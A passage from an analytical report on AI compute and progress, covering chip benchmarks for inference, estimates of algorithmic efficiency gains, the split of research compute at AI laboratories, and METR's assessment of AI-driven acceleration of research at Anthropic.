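|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| H200 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| B300, in groups of eight | about 1 | 0.5 |
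| GB300, in a rack of 72 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubin | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Arithmetic speed greatly understates the progress from the H100 to the GB300 but overstates the progress from the GB300 to Rubin. Rubin's gain on the index over the GB300 is much closer to its 2.4-fold gain in memory bandwidth than to its 3.5-fold gain in arithmetic speed.

Kimi K2.6 helps explain the H100's very low score. At 262,000 tokens, the length in Epoch's modelled task, the model's cache takes about 9 gigabytes per user. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take 500, which leaves room for about 15 caches. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes and room for 68. A GB300 rack has room for about 2,200, or roughly 31 per chip, compared with fewer than two on the H100s. When the weights nearly fill the chips, a moderate increase in memory can multiply the number of users.

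The ratios depend heavily on the task. The benchmark company Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can run while keeping each above a set speed. A GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 41-fold difference per chip, compared with eightfold on Epoch's index. The minimum speed particularly disadvantages older chips, because they can't make up for low bandwidth by serving more users more slowly. Artificial Analysis developed the test with advice from chip makers, among others, and the result depends on both the chips and the software that each system ran.

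Estimates of industry-wide progress also depend on the measure used. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Both rates are well below the roughly tenfold annual growth in tokens that Google and other providers process, though those token counts combine large and small models.

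## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms

Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. Published estimates of the annual reduction range from about twofold to sixtyfold. They differ partly because researchers measure different things, and partly because some of the best methods save little computation in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

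### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP a training run performs. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more FLOP an older reference method would need to get the same result. If today's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2020, the 2020 methods would need 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a run of 10^25 FLOP today. "Algorithms" here means nearly everything except hardware and its cost, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the choice and cleaning of the training text.

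Gains from compute and algorithms multiply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 41 per cent of that growth.

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency because they can't observe it directly in published models. They know roughly how good each model is and how much compute it took, and they credit algorithms with any improvement the compute doesn't explain. If they overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of two, they underestimate algorithmic progress by the same factor.

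### Estimates from published models

For several years the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used the scaling law for loss, but let each parameter and each token of training text become more valuable over time:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters (N) and tokens (D). Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. In a fit to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). The physical compute used for training grew faster than this and contributed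 more of the improvement.

The range is wide because later models were usually larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The data also end before reasoning models appeared, and the analysis counts only improvements that lower the loss.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues used the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models from different dates, and found that the training compute needed for the same capability fell about sixfold a year. They describe this as higher than earlier results but broadly consistent with them. One likely reason for the higher figure is that a capability score also reflects what a model learns after pretraining. Ivanov found that models with public weights made about half their progress at a fixed loss, which suggests how much a loss-based estimate can miss.

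But capability scores can also overstate how much progress comes from better algorithms. A reasoning model does better partly because it uses more compute to answer each question, and training compute does not include this extra compute.

In late 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher estimated a much higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year, for what he called catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's level of ability. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is attainable and often know how the first developer reached it.

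There are good reasons not to use these figures as the general rate of algorithmic progress. A small model can be trained on the outputs of a much larger one, and its training compute then doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Developers can also tune a small model to well-known benchmarks. And if the trend follows the model that used the least training compute at each level of performance, a few unusually efficient or mismeasured models can determine it.

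The upper figure also gives implausible results over several years. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with about 10^20 FLOP, which cost around $1,000 in the example of the "meek" developer. No known model trained on so little compute comes close to GPT-4. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the developer would need about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far more believable.

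The table shows what each rate would imply if training compute grew fivefold a year and chips contributed a factor of 1.49 to that growth. The percentages are rounded.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Share from algorithms | Share from better chips | Share from more spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15× a year | 41% | 15% | 45% |
| 6× | 30× | 53% | 12% | 36% |
| 16× | 80× | 63% | 9% | 28% |
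| 60× | 300× | 72% | 7% | 21% |

Better chips account for the smallest share in every row. The last two rows are mainly for comparison, since they apply catch-up rates to the frontier.

### Evidence from prices

A different approach avoids training compute altogether. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, asked how much it costs to run a model that reaches a given benchmark score. They collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

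log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a percentage point is harder to gain. β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best scores for their price.

Some of that fall in prices came from cheaper hardware and some from sellers accepting lower profits. To remove most of the second effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with public weights, which sell for close to cost because any company can run them. They then divided the price decline by the improvement in chip price-performance. This left a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. For example, if chips improved 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the two together would cut prices 4.2-fold, and competition would have to account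 for a further factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

This estimate is for running models, so its agreement with the threefold figure for training is partly a coincidence. It may also overstate the contribution of algorithms and understate that of hardware, because the divisor, peak speed per dollar, understates chips' recent progress at inference.

How fast prices fall also depends on the model's performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. When models that were poor value at release are included, the overall decline was almost a factor of two smaller.

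The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and generated more reasoning text. When Gundlach and colleagues repeated their analysis with cost held fixed, scores on GPQA-Diamond rose only about half as fast. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on the mathematics and programming tests. So part of the progress on a capability index that appears to come from better algorithms comes from more inference compute, and the size of that part depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

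### Methods that work better at larger scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as a number that rises over time and doesn't depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the efficiency gain from some of the most important methods depends heavily on the size of the run.

The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find its sources, Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Others described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, so together they explained less than 100-fold and left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

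They found much of the rest by comparing the transformer at several scales with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language before 2017. As compute grew, the transformer's loss fell along a steeper curve, so its advantage widened. After extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. For small models, algorithmic progress had been far slower than people thought.

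A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that for runs above 10^18 FLOP, the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to C^−0.15 with an old method and C^−0.18 with a new one, where C is the compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. The two methods are equally good at C = 1. To match a run of C with the new method, the old one needs C^(0.18/0.15), or C^1.2. The new method's efficiency gain is therefore C^0.2:

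| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1× |
| 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2.5× |
| 10^23 | 10^24 | 10× |
| 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 40× |

If a laboratory invents the method when its runs take 10^23 FLOP and later scales up to 10^26, the gain rises from 10-fold to 40-fold even though the method hasn't changed. An outsider who compares the final model with the old method will credit algorithms with the whole 40-fold gain. But the gain would have stayed at 10-fold without the extra compute, and the extra compute would have helped less without the new method. So there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them, and some of the credit that the previous table gives to algorithms belongs to better chips.

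Experiments by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, are consistent with this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At the rate of threefold a year, the total reduction would have been over 700-fold.

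The largest runs in the experiments used about four million times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so the small contribution from models does not mean that research on them was wasted. Patel and Han point out that much of this research made large runs possible by keeping training stable or getting around limits on memory and bandwidth. Counting FLOP per unit of loss does not capture the main benefit of a method like FlashAttention, which saves time rather than arithmetic.

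The gains from better text, by contrast, may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text. A very large one needs so much text that strict selection would mean training on the same pages many times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP could therefore overstate the value of better text for the largest models, as well as understate the value of better network design.

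### How much scale dependence matters

The objection matters most for predicting what would happen if AI systems took over the research while the supply of chips stayed nearly constant. Past algorithmic progress would then be a misleading guide if much of it depended on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the bias is probably small in the figures AI companies themselves use.

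In Davidson's example, whose numbers are invented, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculates from its scaling curve that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To measure the gain without extra compute, the company should train a model with the new methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and the growth in compute inflated the first estimate by only a third.

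The bias stays small because each comparison covers a short period. In the table above, a threefold increase in compute raises the new method's gain by only 25 per cent, while a thousandfold increase quadruples it. Once both the older and the newer model use the method, its growing advantage also stops affecting the comparison. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case compute would grow even less between measurements.

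That is a reasonable defence of figures measured this way, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they use this method, and Davidson asks them to publish the results of both calculations. The defence doesn't apply to estimates that compare methods from 2012 with those from 2023, because the largest training runs grew by many orders of magnitude in that time.

### Anthropic's disclosure of its training compute

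In the 4 December 2026 article that gave Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan considers a model's loss a much better guide to its ability than total training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available when they came out, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

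In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it applies only to "most" models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

The disclosure matters for any estimate that assumed larger runs. Suppose an analyst compares GPT-4, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, with a Claude model released three years later, and assumes that the Claude model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4. Physical compute would appear to have grown 25-fold. Suppose the analyst also finds that algorithms improved threefold a year, or 27-fold in total. If the Claude model really took 10^26 FLOP, compute grew only fivefold, and algorithms must have improved 135-fold, or 5.1× a year, to produce the same total progress. Their share of that progress rises from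 about half to three-quarters, and it would be larger still if the run was smaller.

The correction doesn't affect estimates that didn't use Anthropic's training compute, such as the 2024 fit, the price analysis or the small-scale experiments. It may not apply to other companies either. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he cannot see their data. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the compute of each model, so Anthropic's statement provides an upper limit for many models but not a growth rate.

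Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research and development. Both can be true because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and for generating training data. It could spend ten times as much compute on finding a good training recipe as on the final run, but a measure of training compute would include only the final run.

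Laws that use training compute to identify the most capable models have the same problem. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25. McCandlish says regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain, in a fit for METR, estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. Techkoll reports that METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The speedup could come from more compute, better algorithms or both.

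The loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much effective compute this required, but the estimate depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on that code, which is unknown. If that minimum is 0.5 and the rest of the loss shrinks as it does for ordinary text, the fall took about 12 times as much effective compute. With a minimum of 0.6 it took 36 times as much, and with 0.7 about 880 times.

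If compute had grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown about 870-fold over those two and a half years. Unless the minimum is above about 0.7, the recent fall has therefore brought OpenAI's loss no lower than the usual trends would have. The calculation is crude because the exponent comes from other models and other text, but it suggests that the flat period before 2026 needs explaining as much as the steep one after it.

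The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation along these lines in *gw's Shortform* and thinks METR should have included it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw suggests that once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could combine all the methods it had accumulated and use the computing capacity it had added in the meantime. It then had time for another, larger run before GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the one that alternatives must improve on.

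Anthropic's curve gives some support to this account. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and suggested that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. By the figures in 机器之心's report, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from March 2023 to April 2026. Since then it has fallen at a similar rate counting only released models, and about twice as fast including the company's best internal model, so neither change is close to sevenfold.

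A second possibility is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do much of the work. A backlog could produce the same loss curve, because a method found in 2024 and first used in 2026 affects the curve in the same way as one found in 2026. A third possibility, raised by Ord, is that newer models have trained on more code, though Ivanov found little sign of such a bias in models with public weights. METR's capability index, like the ECI, shows no matching break. That would fit both Ord's explanation and METR's suggestion about how models use additional output.

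Several kinds of data would help separate these explanations:

- **The training compute of each model.** If it jumped in early 2026, much of the fall may have come from chips that OpenAI had bought earlier or used for something else.
- **Old methods at the new scale.** A 2025 recipe trained with 2026 compute would show how much of the fall needed no new algorithms. A 2026 recipe trained with 2025 compute would show how much the new methods achieve without more chips.
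- **The dates of the individual improvements.** If efficiency in small test runs rose steadily through 2024 and 2025, OpenAI had a backlog. If it began to rise faster only in 2026, research really did speed up.
- **Losses on other kinds of text**, calculated in a way that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. A fall confined to code would point to a change in the training data.

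## How the supply of computing affects the pace of research

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same kinds of chips used for training. Faster chips therefore speed up the search for better algorithms, though usually by less than the chips improve, because people still have to think of ideas and interpret the results.

### The research loop

A faster chip directly shortens only one step of AI research, the experiment. A researcher starts with an idea, such as a form of attention that needs less compute, and writes the code for it. They then run an experiment by training one test model with the change and another without it, and comparing the two. The result helps them come up with the next idea.

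Suppose one round of this loop takes ten days: two for the idea, three for the code, four for the experiment and one for studying the result. Doubling the chips' speed halves the experiment time and shortens the round to eight days, so the researcher completes 25 per cent more rounds. Faster chips help more when AI has already sped up the other steps. If an AI system has cut the coding from three days to 0.3, a round on the old chips takes 7.3 days, more than half of it spent on the experiment, and doubling the chips' speed allows 38 per cent more rounds.

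Researchers can also run several experiments at once if they have more chips. This works well for testing unrelated ideas, but it helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, because splitting a single experiment among more chips soon runs into limits on batch size and communication.

Most tests use small models, which need little computing but can give misleading results. In multi-query attention, all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, so the model needs much less memory for its cache. When the method appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so they saw little benefit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses it as an example of a method that helps large models far more than small ones. Google later used it in PaLM.

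A small test can even rank two methods in the wrong order. In the earlier example, removable loss shrinks as C^−0.15 with the old method and C^−0.18 with the new one. If the new method's removable loss is 10 per cent higher at 10^18 FLOP, the two are equal at about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the new method does better in every larger run. Researchers can discover this by training both methods at several sizes and comparing the slopes. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's team for such work, Science of Scaling, described the approach in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

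Extrapolation can still fail if the slope changes or if training becomes unstable only in large models, so laboratories want some tests close to full size. These tests need more compute as the final runs grow. If the compute used for final runs grows fivefold a year and the compute available for research grows fourfold, a laboratory can run 20 per cent fewer tests each year at a given fraction of full size.

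Many useful ideas have needed little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors used. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute used to develop them doubled each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster. Barnett calculated that about half of the 36 would have been possible even if everyone had been limited to eight H100 GPUs.

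But a count of innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, which produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace. Barnett's figures also cover the original development of each idea, but a company deciding whether to use that idea in an expensive run may need larger tests of its own.

### Where research compute goes

Research compute includes everything a laboratory uses to develop models: experiments, the generation of training data, models it never releases, and the final runs that produce the released ones. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies:

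| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to publish their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figures are an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the models released about a quarter after each period of spending, estimated the FLOP needed to train them, and converted it to dollars:

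cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that most runs used NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, at 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning. The chips cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million.

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true share may be lower than the table shows.

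The table's figures are also in dollars, and a dollar buys more FLOP when spent on a final run than on other research, because experiments fail, need debugging and leave chips idle between runs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30 per cent utilisation and its other research 15 per cent, final runs accounted for about 18 per cent of the computation but only 9.6 per cent of the spending.

OpenAI spent over nine times as much on its other research compute as on the final runs. That money could have paid for about 940 tests, each costing 1 per cent as much as the final runs combined.

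Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can read published papers, train on the leading models' outputs, or know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Anthropic published figures on its own compute allocation in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July, research driven by AI used about 12 per cent of the company's research compute and safety work used about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure measures the share of final runs. Anthropic tracks the allocation partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research, according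 to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The 12 per cent figure also shows that research now uses chips for some of its labour as well as for running experiments.

### A formula for the speed of research

Much of the recent debate uses a simple formula for progress in algorithms:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

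Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, with a formula that calculates the speed of research by multiplying labour and computing, each raised to an exponent. Labour includes work by both people and AI. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling only one helps less, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and chips are of no use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

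The table shows the effect of increasing only a laboratory's research compute. The last column gives the increase in labour that would have the same effect.

| Research compute | Speed of progress | Equivalent increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.20× | 1.4× |
| 2.5× | 1.51× | 2.1× |
| 4× | 1.87× | 3.1× |
| 10× | 2.82× | 6.6× |

The first row is close to the increase in computing power that the same money buys after a year of chip progress, which makes algorithmic research about 20 per cent faster. The second row matches the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, which makes algorithmic research about 50 per cent faster.

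Ideas get harder to find, so these gains don't keep speeding up progress. Researchers can remove duplicated pages from the training text or correct the balance between model size and data only once, and the next improvement usually takes more work. If research compute grows 1.5-fold every year, part of each year's 20 per cent gain is needed just to maintain the previous pace.

Nobody has measured the exponents precisely. Company budgets can be used to check them, because a company that wants the most progress for its money should divide its spending in proportion to the exponents. By this rule, it would spend $1.22 on staff for every dollar of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and at most $2.9 billion on staff, since the second figure also includes other expenses. MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times as much on research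 compute as on staff.

If these budgets were well chosen, the exponent on compute is at least 0.59 for Anthropic and higher for the Chinese companies. At 0.59, multiplying compute by 1.5 makes research 27 per cent faster, and multiplying it by 2.5 makes it 72 per cent faster. But the budgets may not be well chosen, because a company might want to hire more good researchers than it can find, or buy chips now for work it plans to do later.

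### Substitutes and complements

The formula assumes that enough labour can always compensate for a shortage of chips. Economists use a more general version in which a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one input replaces the other:

speed = [0.55 × L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45 × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L and C are labour and research compute relative to today's levels. Above σ = 1 the two are substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back progress. As σ approaches 1, the expression turns into the earlier formula. The differences become clear if AI supplies a great deal of extra labour while the chips available for experiments stay the same:

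| | 10× labour | 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 318× |
| Earlier formula (σ = 1) | 3.5× | 45× |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 2.0× | 2.2× |

In the last row, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 2.2 times its present level. What happens if AI takes over research therefore depends heavily on σ, but researchers can learn little about σ from past experience, because laboratories have never had a thousand times more labour per chip.

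In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how each company's mix of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first specification uses the total amount of research compute as the compute input. Companies had greatly increased their compute per researcher as compute got cheaper, so this specification gave an estimate of σ well above 1, which means that compute and staff are substitutes.

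The second specification divides research compute by the size of the leading models to estimate how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The leading models had grown so much that the number of these experiments per researcher had not risen much. This specification gives an estimate of σ of about zero, which makes compute and labour strong complements.

The same history supports opposite conclusions, depending on how close to full size an experiment has to be. Barnett's catalogue suggests that many ideas don't need large tests, but multi-query attention shows that some do. The truth probably lies between the two estimates, and data from four companies can't narrow the range much further.

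Chips can also supply labour by running AI researchers, a role that Tadepalli models separately in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Research there consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can perform a share α of them. Even with unlimited chips, people must still do the remaining tasks, which limits total research output to

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ now describes how well one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, output can never exceed six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is over 360 times.

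How much extra chips speed up research depends on the share of research tasks AI can do. Suppose a laboratory runs AI systems equivalent to ten researchers for each human researcher, then doubles the chips that run them. In Tadepalli's model, research output rises by 11 per cent if AI can do half the tasks, but by about 83 per cent if it can do nine-tenths of them.

Tadepalli also asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. For that to happen, AI progress would have to raise both the share of tasks AI can do and the output per chip fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each condition holds if its ratio is above 1. The estimated ratio is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) for the share of tasks, but only 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for output per chip. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model deliberately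 leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the true chance is lower if experiments and labour are complements.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-documented case of research speeding up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating the company's work. The team studied test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

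METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes mattered more in late 2025.

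Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure is 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when METR added the latest unreleased internal models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders have to take much of the 80 per cent on trust.

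Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this increase at four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, which brings Cotra's guess to around ten times.

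If the exponent on labour is 0.55 instead of one-half, a speedup of 2.5 times requires about 5.3 times as much labour, and a speedup of 3 times requires about 7.4 times as much. These figures don't account for ideas running out. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra defines tenfold productivity as researchers getting as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which is more than a company could achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

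The same arithmetic had made some researchers sceptical of earlier claims. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered even a fourfold gain in productivity very unlikely. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that overall research would double in speed when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. The formula gives about the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99.

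#### Did research compute grow too?

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate, but Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic would have held it to that rate. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas ready to test, and each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable. If chips still cost the same, the optimal choice under the formula is to give researchers K times as much compute. Research then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80 per cent is split in the same proportion, AI assistance accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration and extra research compute for 36 per cent.

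More compute also reduces the gain in researcher productivity needed to explain the data. If researchers had three times as much compute as the old trend predicted, they would need to be only three times as productive for algorithms to improve three times as fast.

METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because final training runs can be a small part of research compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and chips may not have been available at a constant price. If every doubling of research compute made the next chip 2.5 times as expensive, the best response to a K-fold rise in productivity would be to use only K^0.29 times as much compute. Labour would then account for about 80 per cent of the joint effect of labour and compute, instead of 55 per cent.

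Anthropic's compute spending gives a rough test of how much compute growth could have accelerated research. Compute was also growing rapidly in the earlier, slower period, so only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration. Figures from You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* and Epoch's total of $6.8 billion for 2025 imply that spending grew about fourfold a year until 2025 and slightly under fivefold a year since. By late 2026, spending was about a quarter above the old trend, enough to make research roughly 10 per cent faster.

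This suggests a smaller role for compute than Tadepalli's 36 per cent, unless Anthropic shifted a much larger share of its chips to research. Such a shift is possible, but the figures also include the chips that serve its customers, and the number of customers grew quickly. The 2025 figure comes partly from press reports of the company's projections and may not cover exactly the same costs. Data on research compute alone would settle the question.

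The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, METR could reasonably count the chips' effect as a result of AI. But a forecaster who wants to know what happens when the supply of chips stops growing needs to separate the effect of chips from that of AI. So does a regulator considering limits on research compute, which Tadepalli thinks the result favours.

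#### Did reinforcement learning arrive late?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has suggested another cause of the acceleration, that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning late. If so, its earlier progress was unusually slow, and some of the later acceleration was a one-time gain that other companies had already made. OpenAI's jump from GPT-4o to o1 shows how large such a gain can be.

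METR found that other causes mattered more in late 2025, and the acceleration is smaller when other laboratories are included. Both findings are consistent with a delayed gain, but neither is decisive, because Anthropic might also be getting more help from AI than its competitors. A delayed gain should fade once the company has caught up, so this explanation becomes weaker the longer the faster pace lasts.

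The answer affects how Anthropic applies its safety policy. The policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, but Cotra explains that the threshold applies only if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research, rather than more compute or other inputs.

### Laboratories with few chips

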